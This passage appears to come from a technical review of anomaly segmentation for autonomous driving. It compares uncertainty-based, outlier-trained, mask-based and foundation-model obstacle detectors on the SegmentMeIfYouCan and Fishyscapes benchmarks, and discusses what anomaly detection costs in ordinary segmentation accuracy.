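Shoeb and colleagues make two objections to the 50-pixel limit. The first is that segmentation's main advantage is picking out small objects such as debris, so the limit may cause the benchmark to underestimate detectors that do this well. The limit hardly affected the 2021 results on the obstacle track. Maximized entropy missed 177 obstacles with or without it, and road inpainting missed 131 with it and 127 without. Those detectors seldom found the tiniest obstacles, so the limit removed few correct detections.

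The loss was greater on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, where the objects are small. Chan and colleagues treat this set as part of the anomaly track, so they presumably used the 500-pixel limit. SynBoost found 68 of the 165 components without the filter and 58 with it, and maximized entropy found 52 without it and 44 with it. The filter removed about 15% of each method's correct detections.

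The second objection is that the filter penalises detectors too little for small, scattered false alarms. The counts strongly support this objection, since the filter excludes about four fifths of maximized entropy's false components on the obstacle track from its score. A real car might well ignore such specks too, for instance by checking whether they persist across video frames. But that would be part of the car's own system, and a test on single images cannot measure the delays and missed obstacles it would cause.

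## Why softmax and Bayesian uncertainty scored so badly

Detectors that rely on the segmentation network's own uncertainty are near the bottom of the SegmentMeIfYouCan rankings. They are based on the plausible idea that a network should make confident predictions about things like those in its training data and uncertain ones about everything else. If that were true, high uncertainty would mark every unknown object, and a car would hardly need a separate anomaly detector.

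### How the scores work

Let p_c be the softmax probability of class c at one pixel. Two scores need only a single run of the network:

- maximum softmax score = 1 − max p_c
- softmax entropy: H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It peaks at ln 19, or about 2.9, when all 19 classes are equally likely.

Bayesian methods estimate how much the prediction would change if training had produced a different but equally plausible network. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers use a small sample. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network M times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture, whose training started from different random weights. Both methods average the M predictions to get p̄, and in the benchmarks both use mutual information as the anomaly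 score:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pᵐ)

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, which remains even when they all agree. The difference is large only when the predictions contradict each other. A made-up example with two classes, person and vegetation, and two runs shows how the scores differ:

| Pixel | Run 1 (person / vegetation) | Run 2 (person / vegetation) | Maximum softmax score of the average | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
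|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border between a person and a bush | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unknown object, runs disagree | 98% / 2% | 2% / 98% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Unknown object, runs agree | 98% / 2% | 98% / 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |

Entropy is high both at ambiguous borders and on unknown objects where the runs disagree, while mutual information is high only on the objects. When every run confidently gives an unknown object the same wrong label, all three scores are low.

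Blum et al. and Chan et al. both print the mutual information formula with a wrong sign, so it adds the two terms. With that formula, the border pixel would have the highest score in the table. This is probably a misprint, since both papers describe the score correctly in words.

### Results on the two benchmarks

On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images, Blum and colleagues measured an AP of 1.8% for maximum softmax, 2.9% for softmax entropy and 9.8% for Bayesian DeepLab, their dropout detector. Random scoring would give 0.3%. All three also had a high FPR95, at 44.8% for both softmax scores and 38.5% for Bayesian DeepLab. The best AP on these images has since risen above 93%.

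Chan and colleagues added an ensemble and tested on four sets of real images. The table gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent:

| Test set | Chance AP | Maximum softmax | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 28.9 / 69.5 | 17.7 / 91.1 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 3.7 / 50.6 | 1.1 / 77.2 |
| Lost and Found, NoKnown | 0.8 | 30.1 / 33.2 | 36.2 / 36.0 | 2.9 / 82.0 |
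| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 0.3 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 14.4 / 47.8 | 0.3 / 90.4 |

A random detector has an FPR95 of 95%, so the ensemble was barely better than guessing on RoadAnomaly21. On the Fishyscapes images, its AP was no better than guessing. The object counts were just as poor. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, softmax found 29 of the 262 components in RoadAnomaly21 and reported 714 false ones. Dropout found 37 but reported 1,391 false ones, and it took about 20 seconds per image. The best detectors now have an AP above 95% on both RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21.

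### Confident predictions about unknown objects

One cause is that unfamiliar input can make a network more confident. The last layer computes each class output as a weighted sum of features. If an unknown object produces the same pattern of features as a person, but three times as strong, the gap between the outputs for "person" and the next class also triples. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Chan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, which showed that networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. The inputs in that proof are more extreme than a tiger on a road, but the network that labelled a tiger "person" was also confident.

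Softmax also discards information, because only the differences between outputs affect the probabilities. A pixel with outputs of 10 and 8 gets the same probabilities as one with outputs of 2 and 0. If known objects tend to produce large outputs, the second pixel is more likely to be an anomaly, but softmax and entropy score the two alike. Maximum logit keeps this information by using the negative of the largest output before softmax as the anomaly score.

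Dropout and ensembles help only if the sampled predictions differ. But all members of an ensemble learn from the same images and labels, so they can easily make the same mistake.

### Uncertainty at class borders

Uncertainty is often high at pixels that contain nothing unknown. The image is blurred and the hand-drawn labels are imprecise where road meets pavement, so a well-trained network should give both classes substantial probability there. Shoeb and colleagues therefore consider entropy reliable only when there are no ambiguous pixels. Mutual information is supposed to remove this ambiguity and leave only the uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs, but they note that the two are strongly correlated in practice and hard to separate.

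In a side experiment, Blum and colleagues used these scores to find pixels that the network had mislabelled, mostly among known classes, in images from several driving datasets. Maximum softmax had an AP of 67.4%, compared with 38.9% for random scores, so it was useful for detecting ordinary mistakes. For the dropout network, the entropy of the averaged prediction worked better than mutual information (73.8% and 70.4%), which makes sense if many of the mistakes come from ambiguity.

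Borders and other difficult background matter most when the benchmark scores the whole scene. Softmax's AP is 30.1% on NoKnown, where only the road counts, and 5.6% on the Fishyscapes validation images. Anomalous pixels are rarer in the Fishyscapes set, but if error rates had stayed the same, that alone would have lowered AP to no less than about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes largely from false positives beside the road, although the two sets also contain different selections of images.

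### Unfamiliar road surfaces

RoadObstacle21 scores only the road, so class borders should matter less there. But it also contains unfamiliar surfaces. These probably caused the low scores of PEBAL and embedding density, and they seem to have caused errors with dropout too.

Dropout's AP fell from 36.2% on NoKnown to 3.7% on RoadObstacle21. Anomalies are rarer in RoadObstacle21, but that alone could have lowered AP only to about 18%. Dropout's FPR95 also rose, from 36.0% to 50.6%. A later method, PGN, scores a pixel by how strongly the training loss would change the network there. Its AP also fell, from 69.3% on NoKnown to 16.5% on RoadObstacle21 according to Shoeb and colleagues, while rarity would explain a fall only to about 47%.

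But unfamiliar roads do not explain the results of plain softmax. Its AP of 15.7% on RoadObstacle21 is about what its NoKnown score would predict, given that anomalies are rarer in RoadObstacle21, and its FPR95 fell from 33.2% on NoKnown to 16.6%. The new roads may have affected softmax less because of its scoring rule, or because it ran on a different network.

### The detectors ran on different networks

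Chan and colleagues ran softmax on a network with an mIoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. They ran dropout on an older network, for which they list 80.3%. That figure is probably too high, because it belongs to the original network without dropout. Blum and colleagues, who built the dropout version, had to insert dropout layers into a smaller variant and retrain it, and they measured 73.8%.

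The softmax network's 90.3% also looks odd. Shoeb and colleagues reached only 83% in 2025 with the much newer DINOv2 backbone, so the softmax network may have trained on some of the validation images. The real difference in quality is therefore unclear.

The choice of network seems to have affected the results. Dropout, the void classifier and embedding density all ran on the older architecture, and all three had a lower AP than softmax on RoadObstacle21 but a higher one on RoadAnomaly21. They score anomalies in very different ways, so the network they share is a plausible explanation for this pattern. The table therefore does not show that dropout is worse than softmax on unfamiliar roads. Fishyscapes gives somewhat better evidence in dropout's favour, because dropout beat softmax there despite running on the less accurate network.

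The ensemble's results are the hardest to interpret because Chan and colleagues don't list its network or mIoU, as they do for their other detectors. Averaging several good networks should not normally reduce detection to chance, so the ensemble's members may have been weak or the set-up may have been faulty.

Comparing softmax with ODIN, a method from image classification, avoids these problems because both ran on the same network. ODIN rescales the outputs and slightly alters the image to raise the largest probability before computing the softmax score. It had a higher AP than plain softmax on all four sets, with 51.0% compared with 30.1% on NoKnown. The network's outputs therefore contained more information about anomalies than the plain softmax score used. However, ODIN took about 17 seconds per image, and softmax took about one.

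### A re-test with DINOv2

Shoeb and colleagues compared maximum logit with softmax entropy on a single network, a DINOv2 encoder with a new decoder. Neither score involved any training on outliers. On NoKnown, the results were:

| Score | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 60.2% | 12.9% | 41.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 36.9% | 14.9% | 30.4% |

The network is the same, so the difference must come from the scoring rule, which supports the argument that softmax discards useful information. FPR95 hardly differs, so most of the gain is at strict thresholds. On the obstacle track, the paper reports an AP of 42.73% for both scores, although their component F1 values are 21.9% and 15.0%. One of the AP values may be a copying error, so only the NoKnown results allow a comparison of AP.

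Shoeb and colleagues conclude that maximum logit is much better than maximum softmax, but they tested entropy on DINOv2, not maximum softmax. The two scores can differ a lot. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) lists 47.1% for entropy and 30.1% for maximum softmax on NoKnown. The 47.1% is higher than the entropy result with DINOv2, so a modern backbone does not by itself make entropy a good anomaly score.

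### Newer tests of Bayesian methods

Recent papers often repeat the old dropout result instead of running dropout on a modern network. Brosch and colleagues list an AP of 36.8% on NoKnown, the same as the benchmark entry, and *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) lists the same figure.

Sampling methods do better in tests on other data. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library, compares methods on the same small architecture, a UNet, using the driving dataset MUAD. An ensemble of four networks did best on most measures, including those for detecting unknown objects. This suggests that the near-chance result on SegmentMeIfYouCan came from a problem with the particular ensemble tested there.

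*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested dropout sampling on Mask2Former, a newer segmentation network, with three backbones, and compared it with the best uncertainty score from the same network without sampling. The task was to tell Cityscapes images with an added unknown object from the same images without it. Sampling often improved detection by more than 10%, but the gain varied widely between set-ups. Both groups of images showed the same streets, so unfamiliar roads could not cause false alarms. Each image also got only one score, so the test doesn't show whether the uncertainty was high on the object itself.

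Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, used the encoder of SAM 2, a general segmentation model. They measured how often a wrongly labelled pixel had above-median uncertainty for its image. They also tried a cheaper kind of ensemble, with one shared encoder and ten decoders:

| Method | Cityscapes | Synthetic rain | Synthetic fog | Time per image |
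|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 59 ms |
| Dropout, ten runs | 80.2% | 78.3% | 81.4% | 656 ms |
| Ten decoders | 91.7% | 83.2% | 89.5% | 315 ms |
| Evidential learning | 51.1% | 75.1% | 67.1% | 73 ms |

The ten decoders gave the best warnings on Cityscapes and in fog, while dropout added little for the computation it required. These images contain no added unknown objects, so the results concern mistakes on familiar classes in good and bad weather.

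Evidential learning, the last method in the table, tries to measure a lack of knowledge in a single run. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_c, which cannot be negative. With C classes, the uncertainty is

U = C / (C + Σ e_c)

With 19 classes, U is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 171. Unlike softmax, this formula distinguishes weak evidence for several classes from strong but conflicting evidence.

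Landgraf and colleagues trained their evidential network with a squared-error loss. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* that this loss encourages overconfidence. They combined it with a loss based on the probability the network gives to wrong classes, and trained without outlier images. Their best settings with SegFormer, a transformer network, reached an AP of 64.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 42.1% on RoadObstacle21. These scores are well above the old softmax and dropout results, but PixOOD, which also trains without outliers, reaches 88.9% on RoadObstacle21.

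The method is also fragile. In the 2025 experiments of Brosch and colleagues, raising the weight of the squared-error term from 0.40 to 0.50 cut AP on RoadObstacle21 from 30.7% to 12.2%. Switching to SegFormer caused another problem. Outputs before softmax ranged from about −550 to 1,500 in their older network but only from −30 to 5 in SegFormer, and for 12% of pixels, all of SegFormer's outputs were negative. The original formula converts negative outputs to zero evidence, so those pixels would have had maximum uncertainty even where the segmentation was correct. Brosch and colleagues therefore had to change how the network turns outputs into evidence. Because output ranges differ this much, a maximum-logit threshold chosen for one network may be useless for another.

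## Outlier training, mask models and foundation models on the benchmarks

In 2021, plain softmax scored an average precision of 15.7% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Image resynthesis scored 37% and maximized entropy 85%, and by early 2025 RbA had reached 95%. The other three methods do more than measure an ordinary network's uncertainty. Image resynthesis compares the photograph with a reconstruction, and maximized entropy trains the network on pictures of outliers. RbA also trains on outliers, but uses a network that outputs whole masks. Many of the newest detectors take their features from foundation models, large models pretrained on huge image collections.

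### Comparing the image with a reconstruction

In image resynthesis, a generator draws a new street scene from the segmentation network's labels alone, and a second network compares this scene with the photograph. If the segmentation network labelled a deer as road, the generator draws asphalt there, and the mismatch reveals the deer. The generator also gets many harmless details wrong, such as the colours of parked cars, so the second network has to learn which differences matter.

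Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 52.3% for the method on the anomaly track, nearly twice that of softmax. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, its AP was only 5.1%, slightly lower than that of softmax. The small objects in those images are probably hard to distinguish from the harmless differences.

SynBoost also feeds maps of the segmentation network's uncertainty to the comparison network. Its AP was 70.3% on the obstacle track and 64.9% on the Fishyscapes images. On the anomaly track its AP was 56.4%, only slightly above that of image resynthesis, and its FPR95 was much worse (61.9% compared with 25.9%).

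Road inpainting redraws only the road. Its AP on the obstacle track was 52.6%, but it missed fewer obstacles than any other method in 2021. A later detector, DaCUP, learns what road surfaces look like and discards a detection if it can rebuild the region from its surroundings. It was trained without outlier images, and Shoeb and colleagues list its AP on the same track as 81.5%. These methods are slow because they run several networks one after another on every frame, and none of the current leaders uses reconstruction.

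### Training on outliers

The loss that maximized entropy minimises on Cityscapes scenes and COCO photographs is

L = (1 − λ) × mean over Cityscapes pixels of [−ln p_y] + λ × mean over outlier pixels of [−(1/19) Σ ln p_c]

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, the sum runs over the 19 classes, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest, at ln 19 ≈ 2.94, when all 19 classes are equally likely. If the network assigns 98% probability to "person" at an outlier pixel and spreads the rest evenly, the second term for that pixel is 6.45.

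The anomaly score is then softmax entropy, which does poorly without this training. Finally, meta-classification removes flagged regions that look like false alarms.

PEBAL also trains on outlier images but reached only 5% on the obstacle track, so this training is not enough by itself. New results on ISSU, the dataset of Indian streets, support the view that unfamiliar roads caused its failure. Delić and colleagues report that PEBAL's AP on the road area of the single images was 73.6% after training on Cityscapes and 92.5% after training on Indian streets.

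In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) criticise pasted COCO objects for a different reason. They argue that a network trained on them learns to react to unusual textures, and may then ignore a traffic cone or a bin in the lane because it looks familiar. They therefore cut such familiar objects out of Cityscapes images and placed them on the road. People then removed implausible results, such as floating objects. The resulting training set, Logic-6K, has over 6,000 images.

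LARAD, the detector from Mu and colleagues, had an AP of 89.4% on RoadAnomaly after training with pasted COCO objects. Its AP rose to 92.1% when they added a second set of road anomalies, and to 94.1% with Logic-6K. The training data grew at each step, so some of the gain may come from more images rather than better-placed objects. On the obstacle track, where placement on the road should help most, LARAD has an AP of 90.6%, well below the leaders. Mu and colleagues attribute a similar weakness on Fishyscapes Lost & Found (77.8%) to very small, isolated obstacles, which offer little context.

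### Pixels that no mask claims

RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses a network called Mask2Former. Instead of labelling each pixel separately, Mask2Former outputs a set of masks, typically 100. Mask *i* gives every pixel a value mᵢ between 0 and 1 and comes with probabilities pᵢ(c) for the known classes, plus one for "none of these". The support for class c at a pixel is

q_c = Σᵢ pᵢ(c) × mᵢ

and the anomaly score is

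RbA = −Σ_c tanh(q_c)

The tanh function limits each class's contribution to at most 1, however many masks overlap. Softmax probabilities have to sum to one, but q_c can be near zero for every class. Three made-up pixels show the difference this makes:

| Pixel | Support for known classes | RbA score |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | road 0.95 | −0.74 |
| Kerb | road 0.50, sidewalk 0.50 | −0.92 |
| Crate | road 0.05, car 0.05 | −0.10 |

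The crate correctly gets the highest score. A softmax score would flag the kerb as a possible anomaly because neither class is dominant, but RbA gives it the lowest score of the three because its combined support from the known classes is high. This removes one of the main sources of false alarms in uncertainty scores. When RbA is trained on outliers, it learns to give pasted objects low support for every class.

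Three related detectors also use Mask2Former and outlier images:

- **Mask2Anomaly** trains the network to keep the masks of known objects apart from those of pasted ones. It computes softmax for each mask instead of each pixel.
- **EAM** combines outlier scores from whole masks with scores from individual pixels, and trains all the masks to avoid the pasted objects.
- **UNO** builds on EAM and adds an output that learns to recognise outlier objects directly. It combines this output with the score of the "none of these" class.

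UNO has a slightly lower AP than RbA on the obstacle track (93% versus 95%) but a far higher component F1 (78% versus 57%), and their designs may explain why. RbA flags regions that the known-class masks don't cover, which can include ragged gaps between masks, while UNO is trained to recognize whole unknown objects.

Maskomaly goes further and leaves a trained Mask2Former unchanged. Some of the network's masks happen to respond to unfamiliar objects, and Maskomaly adds these to the regions that don't match any known class. Mu and colleagues list it at 93.4% on the anomaly track. However, its developers chose four masks by number, and that choice applies to one particular trained network. A reproduction in the 2026 road-aware CLIP paper reached only 17.2% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images.

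### Likelihood ratios

Wet asphalt may be as rare in the training images as a crate, and embedding density then gives both the same score. A likelihood ratio also asks how well the features fit a model of outliers:

score = ln p(features | outlier) − ln p(features | known)

Suppose the asphalt and the crate both have a density of 0.001 under the model of known scenes. If their densities under the outlier model are 0.0001 and 0.05, the ratios of outlier density to known-scene density are 0.1 and 50, so only the crate has a high ratio. The method needs outlier images, usually from COCO, to fit the outlier model.

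UEM computes this ratio in a separate module, so the segmentation network stays as accurate on known classes. In the UEM paper's experiments, features from DINOv2 worked better than those from CLIP or from Swin, a network trained with labels. UEM has an AP of 94.4% on the obstacle track, compared with 88.3% for a version that models the features' distribution explicitly.

LR applies the same idea to segments from Segment Anything (SAM). On the NoKnown subset of Lost and Found, Shoeb and colleagues report that, on average, 96% of each region it flags is obstacle, and that its component F1 is 72.6%, compared with 59.3% for RbA. But its FPR95 there is 100%. SAM outlines objects only at the points where it is prompted, so LR probably gives some obstacles no score and can reach 95% recall only by flagging the entire road.

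### Modelling normal features without outliers

PixOOD uses no outlier images. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it scores an image:

1. DINOv2, with its weights unchanged, turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a feature vector.
2. For each known class, a small network rates how well the patch fits the class. PixOOD also measures the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical examples of the class.
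3. From these two numbers, PixOOD computes a likelihood ratio r_c between normal patches of class c and a reference distribution for outliers.
4. It looks up F_c(r_c), the share of training patches of class c whose ratio is no higher.

The anomaly score is

s = 1 − max_c F_c(r_c)

A score of 0.99 means that, even for the best-fitting class, only 1% of training patches fit as badly.

PixOOD has an AP of 88.9% on the obstacle track but only 68.9% on the anomaly track, where its FPR95 is 54.3%. It seems to work well on roads and badly on everything around them. De Martino and colleagues confirmed this with a small version of PixOOD on Lost and Found. AP was 87.5% when they scored only the usual road region, but fell to 0.2%, close to chance, when they scored the full frame. They counted everything beside the road as normal, although the original annotators had left it unlabelled, so some of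 the "false alarms" may be real unknown objects. These can hardly account for such a large fall.

The scored area probably also explains why two papers report very different results for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues list it at 93.6% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found and 96.4% on RoadAnomaly, while Delić and colleagues list it at 40.6% and 66.4%. The higher figures would make PixOOD one of the best detectors on both sets, so it matters which area each figure covers. Mu and colleagues also cite a newer publication of the method, so a change in the detector could account for part of the gap.

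SAFe, the detector of Delić and colleagues, returns to the normalizing flows of embedding density. It takes its features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in two forms. A vision transformer captures the overall scene, and a convolutional network keeps local detail. The flow also models each known class separately, so the density of a feature vector z is

p(z) = Σ_c p(z | c) × P(c)

where P(c) is the share of class c in the training data. In a test with a single flow, modelling the classes separately raised AP from 58.0% to 68.7%, averaged over RoadAnomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets.

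SAFe then averages the scores within segments from SAM 3, the 2025 version of Segment Anything. Embedding density had an AP of 37.5% on the anomaly track and under 1% on the obstacle track, while SAFe is above 95% on both. The original idea was therefore sound, but it needed much better features and, to a lesser extent, averaging within segments.

SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, and SAM 3 accounts for three quarters of that time. PixOOD can be much faster. De Martino and colleagues ran their small version at 75 frames per second on an embedded computer, but they used images 640 pixels wide for that test and 2,048 pixels wide for the 87.5% on Lost and Found.

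### Describing the known and unknown in words

Vision-language models let a detector compare parts of an image with written descriptions. VL4AD measures how closely image features match CLIP's representations of known classes and of possible anomalies. Its AP is 92.9% on the anomaly track but 78.7% on the obstacle track. CLIP learned from captions of whole photographs, which may be why VL4AD handles small obstacles less well. VL4AD also depends on a list of suitable concepts that someone has to write in advance.

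VL-Anomaly, by He and colleagues, uses CLIP during training instead. Its AP on RoadAnomaly21 was 6.4 points higher than that of Mask2Anomaly with the same backbone. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, AP rose from 46.0% to 69.5%. Component F1 on RoadObstacle21 hardly changed, from 69.8% to 70.1%, so language seems to have helped mainly in full street scenes, where there is more background to confuse with anomalies.

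*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* adds CLIP to Maskomaly without retraining. The method fills in the outline of the road and treats the holes in Mask2Former's road mask as possible obstacles. CLIP compares each one with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If the best match has a probability above 80%, the method treats the object as known. Otherwise it gives the object an anomaly score of 0.99.

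This raised Maskomaly's AP on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images from 17.2% to 67.4%. Adding general prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road", which don't name particular anomalies, raised it further to 75.0%. FPR95 stayed at 11.2%, so the prompts did not help with the hardest obstacles.

The method also has an AP of 92.9% on the anomaly track and 93.2% on the obstacle track, but these figures come from the public validation sets of 10 and 30 images, respectively. The obstacle validation images appear to be much easier than the hidden test images. In the same comparison, plain softmax has an AP of 43.4% on them, compared with 15.7% on the test images.

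SAFe uses language only to exclude areas that are unlikely to be anomalies. SAM 3 finds the areas that match "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and SAFe gives them the lowest anomaly score in the image. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this step raised AP from 77.2% to 81.3% but also raised FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. If SAM 3 includes a small obstacle in the road area, SAFe can no longer detect it. Road inpainting similarly missed obstacles that the segmentation network left outside the road area.

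### The leaderboards in 2026

The table combines the SegmentMeIfYouCan scores that Mu and colleagues published in July 2026 and Delić and colleagues in September. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent:

| Detector | Training outliers | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | images | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |
| UNO | images | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| SAFe | none | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |
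| UEM | images | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| RbA | images | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| FlowCLAS | images | 94.3 / 6.6 | 94.2 / 0.1 |
| ULRE | images | 94.2 / 5.8 | 91.1 / 0.2 |
| VL4AD | words only | 92.9 / 3.3 | 78.7 / 0.6 |
| PixOOD | none | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |

FlowCLAS combines a normalizing flow with outlier training, and ULRE adds evidential uncertainty to a likelihood ratio. MultiShiftSeg, which is not in the table, scores 95.3% on the obstacle track.

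AP is close to saturated on both tracks. On each track, the best five detectors are within about two points of each other. Published scores for a single detector sometimes differ by more than that. For example, Mu and colleagues list RbA at 90.9% and 91.8%, several points below the figures in the table, perhaps because they copied an earlier submission. Only component F1 still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

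Fishyscapes Static is saturated too. LARAD has an AP of 98.0% on it, and SAFe has 99.6% on the validation images. It is harder to tell whether Fishyscapes Lost & Found is saturated. Apart from OoDDINO, most recent detectors have an AP between 70% and 90% on it. On Lost and Found itself, PixOOD still ranked first in mid-2026, according to de Martino and colleagues. Its published AP on the NoKnown subset is 85.1%.

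### Better features, outliers or larger networks

Most new detectors change several things at once, so the rankings cannot show which change helped. A few experiments changed one thing at a time. The table shows AP (%) from Shoeb and colleagues, Delić and colleagues, and the road-aware CLIP paper. "Three sets" is the average over RoadAnomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets.

| Change | Detector | Test images | Before | After |
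|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier training | entropy with DINOv2 | obstacle track | 42.7 | 81.5 |
| Outlier training | RbA | obstacle track | 87.9 | 95.1 |
| Outlier training | RbA | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| Outlier training | RbA | Fishyscapes Static | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| Pretraining without labels instead of with them | single flow, ConvNeXt-L | three sets | 51.9 | 68.7 |
| Larger backbone | single flow, ConvNeXt-B to L | three sets | 68.2 | 68.7 |
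| SAM 3 segments and prompts | PixOOD | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 40.6 | 73.1 |
| SAM 3 segments and prompts | UNO | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 81.8 | 89.1 |

Even if the doubtful 42.7% for entropy is wrong, outlier training helped in that experiment, because FPR95 also fell from 4.3% to 1.0%.

Model size matters least. Using the larger ConvNeXt added half a point, while pretraining without labels added 17. The small DINOv2 model that de Martino and colleagues used did about as well on Lost and Found as the large one in the original PixOOD, although the two tests may not have used exactly the same images. Newer features are not always better. When de Martino and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3, AP fell from 87.5% to 78.9%, whereas Delić and colleagues measured a gain of about three points from the same change.

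Outlier training and better networks can partly replace each other. On the obstacle track, maximized entropy reached 85.1% with an older network and outlier images, while RbA reached 87.9% with a modern network and no outlier images. Adding outlier images raised RbA to 95.1%. SAFe then matched that without them, so outlier training is no longer necessary for a top score, although SAFe's pretrained models may already have seen such objects.

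The resemblance between COCO and the test sets probably adds a few points to the scores of outlier-trained detectors rather than explaining most of their improvement. COCO has ten classes of animal, and most RoadAnomaly21 images contain animals. It also has teddy bears, and stuffed toys are among the obstacles in RoadObstacle21. Outlier training improved RbA more on Fishyscapes Static, where the anomalies are pasted like the training objects, than on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. But it also helped on the real images of Lost & Found, and PEBAL kept most of its AP on Fishyscapes when it trained with a single COCO class. Shoeb and colleagues note that little research has examined how the choice of outliers affects detection, so the size of this effect is still uncertain.

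Unfamiliar streets show a larger difference between the approaches. The table gives AP on ISSU for detectors trained on Cityscapes:

| Detector | Road only, video frames | Full scene, single images |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 37.9 | 56.4 |
| UNO | 49.1 | 55.5 |
| PixOOD | 84.3 | 11.4 |
| SAFe | 85.8 | 32.1 |

PixOOD and SAFe, which model normal features and train without outliers, score much higher than the other detectors on the road but lower in the full scene. This may be because Indian shop fronts and vehicles look unlike anything in Cityscapes, so a model of normal features treats them as anomalies. Training on Indian streets instead raised AP in the full scene to 79.1% for RbA and 58.8% for SAFe. Much of the error in the full scene therefore came from ordinary things that the detectors had not seen in training.

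## What anomaly detection costs in ordinary segmentation accuracy

Most of the detectors trained on outlier images change the network that labels roads, cars and pedestrians. A self-driving car uses those labels in every frame, while unknown objects are rare, so even a small loss of ordinary segmentation accuracy could outweigh better anomaly detection.

### Why retraining affects the known classes

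A segmentation network uses the same weights for every pixel. In the last layer, the output for a class is typically a weighted sum of the pixel's features, f = w · z. Suppose a training step lowers the output for "car" by δ at a pasted suitcase with features z₀. If the step changes only w, the same output at any other pixel with features z falls by

δ × (z · z₀) / (z₀ · z₀)

If this ratio is 0.8 for a real car, the car's output falls 80% as much as the suitcase's. The labelled cars in the training images push the output back up, so the final weights are a compromise. The pixels of known classes most at risk are those that resemble the outliers, such as a van with an odd load. Retraining earlier layers also changes the features. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, 2024) gives this change as the reason outlier training harms known classes.

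Blum and colleagues reported the mIoU of each detector's network on the Cityscapes validation images, because they thought anomaly detection should not come at a high cost in segmentation. The table also gives AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the best detectors now exceed 93%:

| Method | mIoU | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, softmax entropy | 80.3 | 2.9 |
| Original network, embedding density | 80.3 | 4.3 |
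| Entropy training on void pixels | 79.0 | 1.7 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 73.8 | 9.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 70.5 | 34.3 |
| Void classifier | 70.4 | 10.3 |

Entropy training and the void classifier both used the void pixels of Cityscapes as outliers, but entropy training lost 1.3 points of mIoU and the void classifier lost 9.9. This is probably because entropy training can make a prediction less confident without changing the top-ranked class, and mIoU depends only on that class. The void classifier has an extra output for void, and any pixel of a known class assigned to it counts as an error. Bayesian DeepLab needs no outliers, and its loss in accuracy comes from the smaller network it runs on.

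Later reported losses in segmentation accuracy are smaller. In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues measured a fall of 1.6 points for maximized entropy and 2.5 for RbA. Outlier training lowered the accuracy of their DINOv2 network by about 2 points, from 83%. Nayal and colleagues also found that DINOv2 made the problem worse and that the training had to be carefully adjusted.

A small average loss can hide a large loss in one class. An average loss of 2.5 points over 19 classes could mean that every class lost 2.5 points, or that one class lost 47.5 and the others lost nothing. The second case would be far more dangerous if that class were "person".

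### Ways to avoid the loss

**Scoring a frozen network.** Computing an anomaly score from a frozen segmentation network does not change the labels it predicts. Maximum softmax and maximum logit need almost no extra computation, but more elaborate scores can need much more. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) reports that a segmentation network took 60.9 ms to process a two-megapixel image. Adding a version of maximum logit that standardises the outputs raised this to 75.4 ms, while SynBoost, which reconstructs the image, took over a second.

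SAFe also leaves its pretrained backbones frozen, but Delić and colleagues had to train normalizing flows with 258 million parameters, and the system takes several seconds per image. The flows also produce its class labels, so freezing the backbones does not guarantee that SAFe will match the accuracy of an ordinary segmentation network. To keep an ordinary network's labels, a car would have to run that network as well as SAFe.

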